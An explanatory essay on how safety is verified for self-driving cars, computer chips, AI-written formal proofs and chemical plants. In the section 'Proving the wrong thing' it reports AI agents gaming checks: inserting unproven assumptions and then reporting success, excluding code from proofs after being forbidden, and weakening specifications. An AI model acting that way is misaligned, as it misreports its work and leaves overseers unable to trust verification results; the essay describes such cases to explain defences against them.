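Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles on successive versions of the software. Developers release new versions regularly, and a change meant to fix one failure can introduce another. Strictly speaking, a developer applying the 3/n rule to a new version therefore has to count miles from zero again.

Butler and Finelli examined a common alternative, extrapolating from the bugs already fixed. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's chance of failure from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would meet their strict target after 23 fixes. But each bug appears more rarely than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

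The rarer a type of crash is, the longer it takes to notice that new software has made it more frequent. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and gets new software every month. At Waymo's average rates, it would have about 13 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that to about 27, the company would probably notice. If serious crashes doubled, from about one every five months to two, nobody could detect the change before the next update. A month without deaths supports only a claim of at most 15 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the 2013 rate for human drivers.

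The developer can carry old evidence over by arguing that the change does not affect safety, but for very low failure rates the argument has to be extremely strong. Suppose the old version of a program fails once in a billion hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an update has raised this to once in 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

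which is 11 times the old one. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the engineers have misjudged the update.

Hardware changes also limit how far a developer can reuse old recordings. A developer can replay them through new software, although the recorded traffic will not react to the software's decisions. If the vehicle gets a new camera or laser scanner, however, the recordings contain only data from the old sensors. The developer then has to either simulate the new sensor's output and validate the simulation, or drive the miles again.

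Waymo evaluates each software release before putting it on the road and documents its reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe enough. It treats the published crash data as a later check on this process. This seems sensible, and it means that the record counts partly as evidence about how Waymo approves software, even after the software has changed. But to judge the approval process, one should count releases instead of miles. If 30 releases in a row have turned out to be safe, the rule of three still allows a chance of about 1 in 10 that the next one is not. A company that used AI to produce a release every day could reach 30 in a month, but it would not have driven far enough to know whether any of them were safe.

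## Commercial chip design and the growing work of verification

Computer chips should be among the easier products to verify. A driving simulator can omit real hazards, such as a mattress on the road, but a chip's logic works in ones and zeros, and engineers can simulate the same code that software later turns into the circuit. This kind of simulation is mature, and companies have a strong reason to use it because mistakes are expensive. A chip company may have to pay for new masks, the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon, to fix a mistake that a software company could fix with a patch. A set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

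Even so, verification takes about half the time of a typical chip project, and very few chips work the first time.

### From specification to silicon

A commercial chip goes through roughly these steps:

1. Engineers write a specification of what the chip must do.
2. Designers describe the circuit in code, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), which sets out how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each tick of its clock.
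3. Verification engineers write a *testbench*, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated design and checks the outputs. It often picks inputs at random within the rules of the specification.
4. They run the simulation and measure *coverage*, meaning which lines of code have run and which situations on a list have occurred.
5. Formal tools try to prove selected properties for every permitted input, for example that two units never write to the same memory location at once.
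6. Other software turns the code into a physical layout, and a factory makes the first chips.
7. Engineers test those chips in a laboratory. If they find a fault they can't work around, they correct the design and manufacture it again, which is called a *respin*.

Simulation cannot try every possible input. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ of them, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Coverage measurements help engineers see what their tests have missed, but a testbench can run every line of the design's code without checking whether any output is correct. A formal tool can prove that the adder is correct without trying each input, though a complete proof of a whole processor takes much more work.

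### A correct chip can still be unsafe

Radiation can flip a bit in a car's brake controller even if the design has no mistakes. *SafeLS* (2023) explains that random hardware faults like this are unavoidable, so standards such as ISO 26262, for electronics in road vehicles, require protection against them.

The usual protection for the most safety-critical functions is *lockstep*, in which two identical processor cores run the same program, one slightly behind the other, and a circuit compares their results. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) explains that, because of the delay, the cores are in different states when a disturbance hits both at once, so they make different errors and the comparison reveals the fault. Without the delay, a dip in a shared power supply could make both cores produce the same wrong answer, which the comparison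 would miss.

At the strictest safety level, the limit for dangerous random hardware failures is 10 FIT, or ten per billion hours, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, could have four such failures a year within this limit. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure.

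Engineers therefore simulate faults by flipping a bit in a simulated chip and checking whether the protection catches it. *RESCUE* (2019) reports that a typical campaign runs hundreds of thousands of simulations. Flipping each bit of a chip with a million storage elements at 1,000 different moments would take a billion simulations. *Efficient Fault Injection based on Dynamic HDL Slicing Technique* (2020) reduces the work by analysing the code that describes the chip to find which flips could cause a failure.

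Somebody also has to decide what the chip should do after it detects a fault. Shutting down the brake controller keeps it from sending a wrong command, but the driver may still need the brakes.

### What the 2026 survey found

Siemens, which sells chip verification software, surveys the industry every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips (IC/ASIC projects) and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose logic can be changed after manufacture. Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

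Only 5% of the custom-chip respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version needed no respin. In 2024, 14.4% did. If all 320 answered, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the survey has other limitations.

The respondents reported their own results, and several could have described the same chip. Siemens also has a commercial interest in showing that verification is getting harder. According to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), respondents before 2024 came from industry lists, including the membership of the company's own training site, and since then an outside provider has recruited and screened them. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives success rates of 32% in 2020, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024, but the 2022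 and 2024 respondents were recruited differently. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is better, although some questions in 2024 had many missing answers.

The mix of chips may also have changed, since processors and AI accelerators are strongly represented in 2026. If first-time success rates held steady at, say, 20% for ordinary chips and 2% for accelerators, accelerators would have to grow from 31% to 83% of the sample for the average to fall from 14.4% to 5%. A change in the mix could easily explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

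First-silicon success is also an imperfect measure of verification. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design software, says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A chip that fails in the laboratory has cost money but hasn't hurt anyone, so the survey provides little evidence about q, the chance that an accepted design is unsafe.

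The survey included questions about AI for the first time. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of all participants report using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated across verification. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine learning and optimisation, so the 82.8% figure does not measure language model use. Participants mainly use AI to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse coverage. The main obstacles are fitting AI into existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results, rather than cost.

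The survey can't show that AI has failed to help or has made things worse, and Siemens warns against reading the results as evidence of cause and effect.

### Why fewer chips work the first time

Harry Foster, who leads the study, thinks the kind of complexity has changed. Chips now contain many processors, run a lot of software, and have more safety and security requirements. The main concern in Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) is that a finished product can fail when its parts work together under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal check passes.

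Checking does not have to get worse for this to reduce the success rate. As a rough illustration, suppose a team's checks catch 96% of bugs and each bug is independent. The chance of catching all of them is

0.96^48 ≈ 14% for a design with 48 bugs

0.96^73 ≈ 5% for a design with 73 bugs

About 50% more bugs would account for the whole fall. To get back to 14% with 73 bugs, the team would have to catch 97.4% of them, missing about a third fewer.

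In Siemens' blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster lists other explanations: too few verification engineers, inadequate methods, schedule pressure, larger designs and too little automation. He doubts that any one of them is enough. The evidence on staffing is mixed. SemiWiki reports that between 2014 and 2022 the number of design engineers rose by 50% and the number of verification engineers by 144%. Projects then had about equal numbers of each, and the designers also spent about half their time on verification, so verification took up about three quarters of the engineers' time. But Matt Graham of the software company Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that companies now want four or five times as many chips and haven't hired enough people to make them.

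Design size alone is a poor explanation for whether a chip succeeds the first time, at least for older chips. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015), an analysis of the 2014 survey, found that 34% of designs with over 80 million gates succeeded the first time, compared with 27% of those with under 5 million. Teams working on small designs were less likely to measure coverage or use other established methods. Foster argued in 2025 that inexperience may matter again now that carmakers and cloud companies design their own chips. However, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, an opinion piece, points out that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for an industry-wide fall in first-time success.

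Schirrmeister attributes 70% of respins to design errors caused by changes to the specification. Faster simulation would not help much if the testbench and the design both follow the old specification.

Foster's explanation seems plausible, but the survey doesn't separate the effect of complexity from other causes. A better test would compare chips of similar complexity in both years. If their success rate also fell, something other than complexity would have to be responsible.

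### How cheaper checks can lead to more spending

A company can use cheaper verification to spend less on the same chip or to attempt a harder one. Suppose a chip has 10 blocks that all communicate with each other, and checking each of the 45 pairs costs $10,000, for a total of $450,000. If better software cuts the cost per pair to $1,000, checking the same chip costs $45,000. But a chip with 40 such blocks has 780 pairs, so checking it costs $780,000, which is 73% more than the original total even though each check costs 90% less.

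So the large share of project time that verification takes doesn't show that individual checks have stayed expensive. *Siemens Veloce proFPGA CS AI Chip Delivers Verification to Trillion‑Cycle Scale* (Cox, 2026) describes special hardware that Siemens and NVIDIA used to run trillions of clock cycles of verification before the first chip existed. Synopsys (2026) says that the industry now needs quadrillions. Both are vendors' claims, but they give an idea of how fast demand can grow. For a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, a trillion cycles is only about 17 minutes of use, and a quadrillion is about 12 days.

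Safety depends largely on who decides how to use the savings. A carmaker could keep its brake controller small and simple and let the entertainment system become more complicated. Checks would then be cheaper where a failure could kill someone. If the carmaker put both functions on one large chip, it would also have to show that the entertainment system cannot interfere with the brakes.

### Testing the tests with planted faults

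The score for floating wind turbines came from designs that people had already judged good, so nobody could tell how often it would pass a bad one. Chip engineers can create bad designs on purpose through *mutation testing*, in which they make small changes to the code, such as replacing an "and" with an "or", and run the tests on the altered design. *BugGen 2.0* (2026) explains that if the tests still pass, the testbench may have a gap.

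Planting faults in a design gives engineers a direct estimate of how often a check misses a fault, at least for the kinds they plant. It won't reveal a requirement that everybody forgot. Some planted changes don't affect the chip's behavior, so no test could detect them.

Some evidence suggests that AI can improve a testbench. In *VeriBugBench* (2026), the original testbenches exposed 2,256 of 7,358 candidate faults (31%). Adding tests written by a language model raised this to 2,608 (35%), although the gain varied between projects.

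In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI-generated test plans find security faults. They wrote four faulty versions of each of 31 small designs, 124 in total. Some faults removed a permission check, and others weakened the protected state a chip returns to after a reset. The team kept a fault only if a formal tool confirmed that it changed the design's behaviour and that a permitted input could reveal it at the outputs.

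Three AI models wrote test plans from the correct design and a description of what it should do, without seeing the faulty versions. Each plan had to set inputs, advance the clock and state the expected outputs in 4 to 128 steps, and a trusted program would turn it into a testbench. A plan succeeded only if it accepted the correct design in two simulators and rejected the faulty one. With four versions of the instructions and five repetitions, there were 31 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 1,860 attempts.

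The AI service accepted 1,857 of them, but only nine plans passed the team's check of whether they were valid to run. The rest failed because the program enforced a rule about resetting the design that the instructions never mentioned. The team's sample answer also broke this rule. Xiao and colleagues therefore reported no detection rate, so it is unknown how many of the 124 faults the AI plans could find. Counting every invalid plan as a miss would have given a rate of at most 0.5%, mostly because of the missing instruction.

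They did report results for a simple program that used a fixed template and no AI. It found 36 faults with 32 steps, 75 with 64 and 78 with 128. Since the last doubling found only three more, finding the remaining 46 probably requires tests aimed at particular protections, where a language model might be useful.

*GateTruth* (2026) nearly made the opposite mistake. It tested the testbenches that researchers use to grade chip designs, which caught 1,105 of 1,149 planted faults, or 96%. But a reviewer found that if a file of hidden tests went missing, every faulty design would fail for that reason and the program would report a perfect score. Running the unaltered design through the same procedure would have exposed the problem, because that design would have failed too. Xiao and colleagues could have found their problem just as easily by running their sample answer through every step before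 making 1,860 calls.

### Assembling chips from verified blocks

Sankaralingam (2026), who works at NVIDIA, argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* that machine-made designs may be easier to verify than human ones. He proposes a system that would generate and evaluate thousands of chip architectures a week. It would assemble them from parts that engineers have already verified, such as processor cores and memory controllers, so that only the connections are new. He also expects machine-made designs to be more regular and to contain fewer clever tricks that complicate a formal proof.

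Reusing verified blocks could save a lot of money. Suppose a chip has 20 blocks that cost $1 million each to verify, and verifying their connections costs another $3 million. The first chip costs $23 million to verify, and a second chip that connects the same blocks differently costs $3 million.

However, the paper does not measure how hard such chips are to verify. Its experiments test whether language models can propose workable ideas for known design problems. It reports a success rate of 95%, but also counts 471 viable ideas in 475 attempts, which is 99%. A language model did the judging for both figures, and a viable idea must still be developed into a circuit and verified.

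Sankaralingam also says that evaluation, by which he mainly means estimating performance, is no longer the bottleneck. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 275 papers, concludes that generators have become fast while evaluation remains slow and expensive. It also finds that adoption depends more on having ways to verify the output than on what the AI model can do. Sankaralingam's weekly process would reduce 10,000 candidates to one or two that advance towards deployment. That is roughly 50 to 100 a year, whereas the companies Graham was describing struggle with four or five.

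The main difficulty with assembling chips from verified blocks is that the new work is in the connections, where Foster thinks chips increasingly fail. For example, the lockstep cores can each be correct and correctly connected, yet both can still be vulnerable to the same dip in the power supply. Whether the pair is safe depends on the delay between them, which is not a property of either core. Reusing verified blocks works well if each block's specification states everything it needs from the others, but the people who wrote it may not have thought to include requirements for power, heat and software.

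Sankaralingam concedes that new features may fail in ways that neither people nor machines anticipate. He suggests introducing one new feature per generation and making a small number of chips first. These precautions are sensible, but they limit the freedom to explore unusual architectures, which is the main attraction of his system.

A company could also require all blocks to communicate through one standard connection and verify that connection thoroughly. Engineers adding a block to a chip with 40 blocks would then have to check one new connection instead of up to 40. The chip would probably be slower, and engineers would still have to check for interactions that bypass the connection, such as one block overheating another.

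## A processor built with machine-checked proofs

Chip companies usually prove selected properties of a design and test the rest, because proving everything has cost far too much. Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal proof, thinks AI has changed this. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes how he and a small group of AI agents went from application code to a processor design ready for manufacture in five weeks. A computer checked the proofs, and Hickey reviewed none of them. He concludes that machine verification at this speed is "not only economical but essential to productivity".

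### What a proof checker does

Take a circuit that adds two numbers of two bits each. The inputs are a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, each worth between 0 and 3, and the output is s₂s₁s₀. The specification is a single equation that has to hold for every input:

(2a₁ + a₀) + (2b₁ + b₀) = 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀

The circuit adds the way people do on paper. It adds the right-hand bits to get s₀ and a carry c, then adds the left-hand bits and the carry to get s₁ and s₂. A formal proof that it meets the specification can have three steps:

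1. For the right-hand bits, a₀ + b₀ = 2c + s₀. There are four cases, and the checker goes through them all.
2. For the left-hand bits and the carry, a₁ + b₁ + c = 2s₂ + s₁. There are eight cases.
3. The inputs add up to (a₀ + b₀) + 2(a₁ + b₁). By step 1 this equals s₀ + 2(a₁ + b₁ + c), and by step 2 that equals s₀ + 2s₁ + 4s₂.

Trying all 16 possible inputs would be just as easy. But a 64-bit adder repeats step 2 for each further pair of bits, so the same twelve cases cover all 2¹²⁸ inputs.

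Suppose an AI system uses the wrong gate, so that the carry is 1 whenever *either* right-hand bit is 1, and submits the same proof. When a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 0, the left side of step 1 is 1 and the right side is 3. The checker rejects the proof and reports where it failed. The AI can then try again, having lost a fraction of a second of checking and the computation used to write the bad proof.

If you road-test enough unsafe control programs, some will pass by luck. But a proof checker won't accept a proof of a false statement, no matter how many are tried, unless it has a bug. That is why people who build proof systems keep the checker small. Lean, the system Hickey used, checks every proof with one compact program, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

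### From seL4 to proofs written by AI

Finding the proof has always taken the most work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what each program can access. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for every line of code.

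*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains one of the theorems, which concerns capabilities, the tokens that give a program access to something. If none of the kernel's pointers leads to memory that is no longer valid, that must still be true after the kernel swaps two capabilities. The human proof takes three steps, but each uses specialised techniques, and the two language models in the paper's example failed to find a valid proof.

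Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would soon reverse this. He points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker will reject it. He expected proof writing to become fully automatic within a few years, leaving the specification as the main difficulty.

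The results since then mostly support the first half of his prediction. In February 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* described an AI prover that proved 341 of 660 theorems from seL4, or 52%. The best earlier system had proved 27% of a different sample.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. They had a general-purpose coding agent write new proofs, with up to 30 retries per lemma. By July, the agent had proved all the lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt. The whole run took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma, while a single Iris proof can take an expert hours or days.

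The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues say the new proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-line proofs. They also gave the agent 72 lemmas with no existing proof in Lean. It proved them all, although people had already proved much the same mathematics in another proof language.

A bigger limitation is that the agent received the statement of every lemma. Experts had already worked out which intermediate results would add up to a complete library, which is a large part of the work in a long proof. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents without this help on 43 software projects with written specifications. Each agent had 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. It was good at local steps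 but often failed to find properties that hold throughout a program and that many other proofs depend on. With more time or a newer model, an agent would probably complete more projects.

Comparisons with human effort are rarer. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software. He supervised the agents for about six hours on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for something comparable. The developer's time was about 40 times Philipp's, or about 20 times if his time reviewing and preparing instructions for the agents is included. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only. For this scheme, the proofs rule out faults such as reading outside the permitted memory, but do not show that the program encrypts correctly.

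In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent wrote a mathematical document detailed enough for software to turn into formal proofs, using two hours of computing and $70. A person then spent a day reviewing it, compared with about five days for people to write their own version. Making the AI's part free would save only the $70, since nearly all of the cost is the reviewer's time.

### What Hickey proved

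Hickey taught at Caltech and built his own proof system before he had any AI to use with it. For this project he directed five long-running AI agents through ordinary consumer subscriptions. They spent most of the five weeks on number theory, where he developed his working method. The hardware design, the compiler and a small program that switches between tasks together took seven days. He submitted the design on 10 August 2026 to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures many people's small designs together, and revised it before the deadline in September.

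The evidence that the finished circuit matches its specification covers several steps, some checked more strongly than others. Lean's proof checker covers the first step, from the specification to a generated description of the circuit. For the rest, Hickey relies on equivalence checks, in which a solver looks for an input that makes two versions of a circuit behave differently. If it proves there is none, the versions are equivalent. The solver is separate from Lean's checker, so anyone relying on the result has to trust both. Hickey says he had no alternative, because no public tool can translate general Verilog, the language chip software reads, into Lean.

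Three different agents built the three checkers in this chain. The checkers disagreed twice during the project, and the team had to trace the differences byte by byte. These disagreements show that having more than one checker is valuable, but also that the later links in the chain are less certain than the first.

The proofs also cover only part of the chip. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and the first submission had 902 of them:

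| Origin of the flip-flops | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from proof-checked Lean sources | 288 | 31.9% |
| Written directly by AI agents as circuit code | 614 | 68.1% |

A further proof-checked unit with 64 flip-flops was in the code but switched off, so the design software removed it.

The revised design has 1,468 flip-flops. Hickey has not measured what share of them is proof-checked in the new layout, but his breakdown lists 288 in the same kinds of unit as before, which would make the share about 20%. These units multiply and add numbers, or pass data along one bit at a time. The processor core is in the part that the agents wrote directly. An equivalence check can confirm that the manufactured layout should match the agents' code, but not that the code describes a correct processor.

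Calling the chip a "verified processor" would therefore be misleading. Hickey shows that one person can connect a theorem, a compiler and a physical layout in a few weeks, with a stated check for each connection. He compares this with earlier verified systems, which took teams of experts years, but he describes his own design as modest.

The work is a single-author preprint. No chip exists yet, and the manufacturer estimates delivery on 12 May 2027. The proofs are easier to confirm than most preprint results because Hickey has published the files and anyone can run the checker on them, but the records of time and cost require more trust.

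### The ratio that did not hold up

Hickey measured his own time during the last 4.86 days of the five weeks and found that he was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes, or almost eight hours a day. His first count was 44 hours and 25 minutes, but he reduced it after finding that some of the messages recorded as his had come from an agent typing into the other agents' terminals.

At the same rate, the full 37 days would come to about 280 hours. This is a rough guess, since the window began after the agents had finished all the main theorems. The cost is unknown because the subscriptions have no per-request price. In the window, the agents produced 28.07 million tokens and added 56,951 lines of Lean, or about 493 tokens per line, although the paper reports 376.

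None of these figures compares what it took to verify the design with what it took to produce it. Hickey measured such a ratio during the project but withdrew it the same day. A second run changed it by a factor of 52. One of the three runs gave a ratio between 10 and 100, a range the original claim had ruled out. He now has a standing instruction not to quote such ratios, and he deserves credit for reporting the episode.

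A factor of 52 is large enough to change whether verification costs less than generation. If verification costs half as much as generation in one run, it could cost 26 times as much as generation in another, or 96% of the total budget. A company that planned for the first case and got the second would probably give up on proofs.

Such variation isn't very surprising. In the Iris experiment, the slowest lemma took 4.7 hours, nearly 2,000 times as long as the quickest, which took 9 seconds. Kan and colleagues could still report a useful average because they had thousands of lemmas, whereas Hickey had three runs. A better study would have agents build a few dozen designs, once with proofs and once with ordinary tests, and record the computing and human time for each version. It would also count the remaining bugs, since the version without proofs might take less time but have more of them.

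Hickey also supports his conclusion with an argument that does not depend on the ratio. His agents made more than 2,000 changes to the mathematics alone in 37 days, too many for one person to review. Without a checker, he would have had to slow the agents down or accept unexamined work. The checker let him spend his time on the design and on what to prove. This seems right, and in the formula from the first section it reduces F by taking people out of one part of the review. But Hickey had decades of experience in deciding what to prove, and he says his study provides no estimate of what other people would achieve.

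### Proving the wrong thing

Hickey's project kept a numbered list of mistakes that reached 256. They were errors that a proof checker does not catch, such as claims with the wrong scope and badly stated theorems. None was an incorrect proof that Lean had accepted.

For example, suppose the adder's specification requires only that the two right-hand output bits give the remainder when the sum is divided by four. An adder with no third output bit meets this specification, even though it gives 0 for 3 + 1. A formal proof would confirm that it meets the specification for every input.

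Philipp found a more realistic example in his software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely. The program must combine several values in a fixed order to make its encryption keys, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof still passed because no specification covered the order. The two computers even appeared to connect. The mistake became apparent only when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people.

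In another case, a routine encoded two bits at a time, which was right for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. It passed its proofs and the published tests for the smallest version, but failed the tests for the larger versions. In both cases, an ordinary test against something the agent had not written caught an error that the proofs had missed.

An agent can also make its task easier by changing what it has to prove. When some of Philipp's early proofs failed, the agent inserted instructions for the prover to assume the missing facts, then reported success. After he forbade this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof instead. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports the same tendency to weaken statements or add unsound assumptions, and concludes that experts have to audit the formal statements.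 In Ye and colleagues' test, the graders rejected as cheating 14% of the specifications that the best agent left unfinished.

The obvious defence is to write the statements first and prevent the agent from changing them. Kan and colleagues did this by automatically checking that no lemma had disappeared or changed, and by banning new assumptions. Someone still has to make sure the statements are correct. Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand, then let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy. These proofs uncovered several errors that the reviewers had missed.

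A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. "If the first input is greater than 3, the output is correct" holds for any two-bit adder, including a broken one, because a two-bit number is never greater than 3. Planting faults in the design, as chip engineers do to test their testbenches, would help catch this. If the proof still succeeds after someone breaks the adder, the specification is too weak.

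Hickey asks his agents for tests of this kind. He also has them restate each theorem in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the simpler version. A reader who understands the simpler version correctly may underestimate what the agents proved, but won't overestimate it. This makes the specification much easier to review, but it doesn't reveal requirements that nobody thought of, since those will be missing from both versions.

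### Proofs about physical systems

A specification or the model of the machine can leave out part of the problem. Philipp's proofs are about the program's source code, so an error in the compiler could still produce a faulty program. An attacker might also learn a secret key by measuring how long a correct program takes to run. Hickey's proofs exclude semiconductor physics, so a factory defect, or the dip in the power supply that defeats two identical processor cores, would not contradict any of his theorems.

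Some researchers want to extend proofs to the physical world anyway. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the most powerful tool for controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. No system can prove something false, however intelligent it is, and cheap, simple hardware can check its proofs. They would therefore require an AI system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. They also believe people can model physical and social systems precisely enough for such proofs. In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark says the aim is to make harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

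Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic model of the relevant parts of the world. One example in the 2023 proposal is a machine that makes DNA and provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state.

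He also describes how engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so eliminating all software risk would still leave about 80% of the total.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark want engineers to design systems whose safety can be proved, and do not want to prove things about arbitrary systems. The DNA machine would reject any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, so it would not have to work out whether a sequence is harmful. It would also erase its keys if somebody tampered with it. For bridges, engineers could write their existing design rules in Lean, and an AI system could then prove that its bridge follows them. He accepts that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and would aim to prove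 limits on how likely failures are.

This proposal is much more reasonable than the one Dickson attacks, though it would guarantee less. A proof that the machine checks signatures is mostly about software and digital hardware, where the methods in this section work well. Whether the authority signs only harmless sequences still depends on the people who run it.

The bridge example is less convincing. A proof that a design follows the rules would save engineers a lot of routine checking, but the rules may be wrong. A formal proof that Sleipner's wall complied with the concrete code could have been correct, and the platform would still have sunk. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that design rules assume an engineer who wants the bridge to stand up. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still design a bridge that did. An optimiser could produce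 such a design by accident.

Omohundro also mentioned the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed after a container ship lost power and hit it. A critic replied that proving a ship will not lose power is hopeless at the level of basic physics and trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail. A useful model would have to lie between the two and include how often real generators break down.

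Even then, a proof about a ship with two generators might assume that they fail independently. If contaminated fuel can stop both at once, the true risk could be far higher than the proven figure. Checking the proof again would not reveal the problem, because the proof would contain no mistake, so someone has to know that the fuel can stop both generators.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a proof that relies on a model of the world leaves open whether the model is accurate, and he would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. That priority seems right for a bridge or a ship's power supply. His argument is less persuasive for an adder or a signature check, where the model is simple and a proof covers more cases than anyone could test.

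Dickson also points out that, even for simple devices, a buyer who can check the proof still needs to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. Hickey will face a small version of this problem when his chip arrives and he has to test whether the factory made what he designed.

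## Chemical plants and the search for hazards

On 19 December 2007, a chemical reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, most of them at neighbouring businesses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that T2's owners were probably unaware of the chemical reaction that burst the reactor. Simulations and proof checkers are little help with a hazard like this, because somebody has to identify it before a computer can check for it.

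T2 made a petrol additive in batches. In the first step, an operator heated sodium metal with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. Once the sodium melted, it reacted with the compound and gave off heat. The operator normally switched off the heating at about 149°C. At about 182°C, the operator started the cooling by letting water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled away. This time the temperature kept rising. Above 199°C, sodium also reacts with the solvent, and that reaction releases heat much faster. The reactor burst ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem.

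The reactor had a rupture disk, a plate that breaks to release pressure, set at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board found that a disk of any size with that setting would probably have failed to save the reactor once the second reaction began. A disk set at 75 pounds per square inch would probably have opened during the first reaction, letting the boiling liquid carry away heat and chemicals.

### The checks T2 passed

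Several checks had given T2 reassuring results. A specialist firm had refurbished and tested the reactor. Employees said one of the owners had sized the rupture disk for the most hydrogen he expected in normal operation, and the disk was apparently adequate for that amount. The other owner had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor without seeing extreme heating, but he never took them above 193°C.

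T2 had also made 174 batches without an explosion, 133 of them at the final batch size. By the rule of three from the section on automated vehicles, 133 batches support a rate of at most one explosion in 44 batches. At three batches a week, T2 would have made 44 in about 15 weeks. Three of the first ten batches had also become unexpectedly hot, so the record was less clean than it looks.

OSHA's process safety rule would have required a hazard analysis, but it did not apply because the mixture did not meet the rule's definition of a flammable liquid. The equivalent environmental rule did not apply either, because T2 used none of the chemicals it listed. In an earlier study of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals, the Board had found that more than half involved chemicals outside both rules.

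A design consultant recommended that T2 do a hazard and operability study, but the Board found no evidence that it ever did. Because T2 appears to have skipped this important check, a 1998 explosion at Morton International's dye plant in New Jersey is a better example of checks missing a hazard they were meant to find. The explosion injured nine people. Morton had analysed the process's hazards in 1990 and again in 1995, but neither time did it consider a runaway reaction, one of the most common hazards of reactive chemicals.

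### One row of a HAZOP

In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, a team divides the plant into sections called nodes, such as one pipe and its valves. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each combination that makes sense, it asks what could cause it, what would result, what already protects against it and what else needs to be done.

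With T2's cooling line as the node, the table shows how a row for "no flow" might have looked if the team had known what the Board later found.

| Column | Entry for "no flow" of cooling water |
|---|---|
| Cause | The supply valve fails closed, the air system that moves the valves fails, or something blocks the supply pipe |
| Consequence | The batch heats past 199°C, the sodium reacts with the solvent, and the reactor bursts |
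| Safeguard | Temperature alarms, a manual bypass valve, a rupture disk set at 400 pounds per square inch |
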